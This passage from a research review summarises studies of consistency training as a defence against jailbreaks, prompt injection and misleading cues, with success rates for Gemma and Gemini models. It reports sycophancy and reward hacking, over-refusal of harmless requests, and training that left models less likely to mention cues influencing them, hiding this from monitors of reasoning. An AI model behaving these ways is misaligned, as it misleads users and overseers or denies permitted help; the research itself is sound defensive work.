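|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 95.2% | – | 2.1% / 92.2% | 16.9% / 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 93.3% | – | 3.5% / 90.5% | 13.5% / 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 98.1% | 3.9% / 81.9% | 33.7% / 92.4% | 72.4% / 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 97.1% | 6.1% / 69.9% | 11.0% / 89.4% | 56.3% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 98.1% | 11.2% / 87.5% | 2.9% / 73.1% | 52.2% / 95.2% |

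Neither BCT nor fine-tuning on older refusals was clearly better. Fine-tuning on older refusals blocked more attacks but also more harmless requests on the Gemma 3 models, while BCT blocked more of both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The practical advantage of BCT is that developers who change the refusal rules don't have to rewrite the training answers.

The test mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones, and Irpan and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately. The success rate on the new jailbreaks could therefore be much higher than the overall 2.9%.

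They also trained only on requests that the model already refused in their plain form. Africa and Mani (2026) show why this matters in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave and then applied consistency training. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 points on average and BCT by 10.0, although BCT's effect varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. These models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, so training spread the sycophancy to the wrapped prompts.

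### Cues and faults left out of training

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained models to resist one kind of misleading cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five other kinds. It included the control that most paraphrase studies lacked, a model given the same training with two copies of the plain question. On most of the unseen cues, the control model followed the cue about as often as the untrained model.

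BCT reduced cue-following on the training cue in both models tested. The gain carried over to the unseen cues on average in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to follow the only cue that spanned two turns of conversation. The GPT-OSS-20B result resembles Jia and Liang's finding that a model retrained on distractor sentences lost most of its gain when the distractor changed. The Llama result shows that such a loss is not inevitable.

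Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one fault also reduced others. BCT on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. In the same comparison, the success rate of harmful requests went from 0.49 to 0.51, so the drop in sycophancy is hard to attribute to a general resistance to misleading prompts.

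They also trained the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the success rate of harmful requests rose to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Paraphrase training has no such conflict between tasks, because it only trains the model to give every version of an input the same label.

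*CHASE* reports better transfer between attacks. Training on rewrites from an automated attacker that starts without templates protected the model more broadly than training on fixed templates did. However, the defended model also refused harmless requests set in fiction, role-play or games. This is a new form of over-stability, in which the model keeps refusing even when the request is no longer harmful.

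### Opponents who keep searching

Partial transfer to new phrasings is worth less for safety than for handling ordinary users' paraphrases. A reading comprehension model that improves on half of all new phrasings helps the people who use them. But a chatbot that refuses nine out of ten versions of a dangerous request still fails against someone who tries all ten, so safety depends on the worst case, which robust accuracy measures.

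Recent defences show a milder form of a problem that Si and colleagues found in text classifiers. The classifiers did far worse when the attack was run against them again than they did on the rewrites it had produced earlier.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT memorises the surface of its training examples because its target answers never change. In their alternative, the model writes a new response y to the wrapped prompt at each step. A frozen copy, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each word. Training lowers

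log p(yₜ | earlier words, wrapped) − log p₀(yₜ | earlier words, clean),

averaged over the model's own responses, where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. This is a KL divergence, but on text that the current model produces.

The two methods performed almost equally against fixed attacks, which succeeded 0%, 4% and 0% of the time on three models trained with BCT, and 0%, 0% and 1% of the time with the new method. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The new method still blocked about 99% of attempts. BCT blocked a smaller share than it had of the fixed attacks, though the paper gives the average as 87% in its abstract and 95% in its results section.

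The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared BCT and ACT as defences against prompt injection, where text the model processes contains unwanted instructions. On one set of fixed attacks against GPT-OSS-20B, the attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. When the attacker was trained on each defended model, they succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

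ACT also resisted adaptive jailbreaks better than BCT on most of the five models that Shah and colleagues tested, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found BCT stronger against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues used models that write out long reasoning before they answer. BCT trains the model to reproduce all of that reasoning, while ACT acts on about six positions just before the reasoning begins.

### Free-form answers and changed framing

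Two classifier outputs agree if their labels match, but two refusals can mean the same thing and use almost entirely different words. Training a chatbot to reproduce one particular answer therefore requires more than consistent behaviour. Imran and colleagues found that, as a side effect, a model trained with BCT was less likely to mention a misleading cue in its response when the cue still changed its answer. This would make the cue's influence harder to spot for someone monitoring the written reasoning.

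Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model follows the cue. Suppose it gives the suggested answer to 40% of wrapped prompts and 5% of clean ones. With p as the first rate, p₀ as the second, and T equal to 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 otherwise, each response to the wrapped prompt earns

−(p − p₀)(T − p).

A response receives −0.21 if it follows the cue and +0.14 if it resists the cue, regardless of what else it contains. On cues not seen in training, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as BCT did in Llama and more than BCT did in GPT-OSS-20B. It didn't make either model less likely to mention those cues, but it did make GPT-OSS-20B less likely to mention the training cue.

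Free-form answers also make the test results less certain, because another model usually has to classify each response as a refusal or not. When Irpan and colleagues checked their automatic judge on difficult cases, they agreed with it 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether the model had refused a harmless request.

Altered requests also differ from paraphrases because they often add a story or a stated purpose, which can change the right answer. For example, a question about how a poison works may deserve a refusal in one setting and a helpful answer in another. A training pair built as if every added purpose were irrelevant can therefore have the wrong label, much like a paraphrase that drops a "not". This may partly explain why the share of harmless requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT.

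### Whether larger models generalise better

Larger models have had more varied pretraining, so a few examples of refusal might teach them a general rule. Within all three guard families, the larger model had fewer flips before consistency training, on both ordinary paraphrases and unseen styles. On unseen styles, however, the training cut flips by a greater proportion in the smaller LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian models than in the larger ones, and by about the same proportion in both sizes of ShieldGemma.

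The jailbreak results show no clear trend with size either. After BCT, jailbreaks succeeded less often on Gemma 3 27B than on Gemma 3 4B, but slightly more often on Gemma 2 27B than on Gemma 2 2B. The models compared are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

Africa and Mani ran a small test on models with 70 billion parameters, using methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers. These methods had usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in smaller models, but they increased it in the larger ones. The evidence is weak because each condition was run only once, but it gives developers a reason to repeat safety tests at the size they intend to release.
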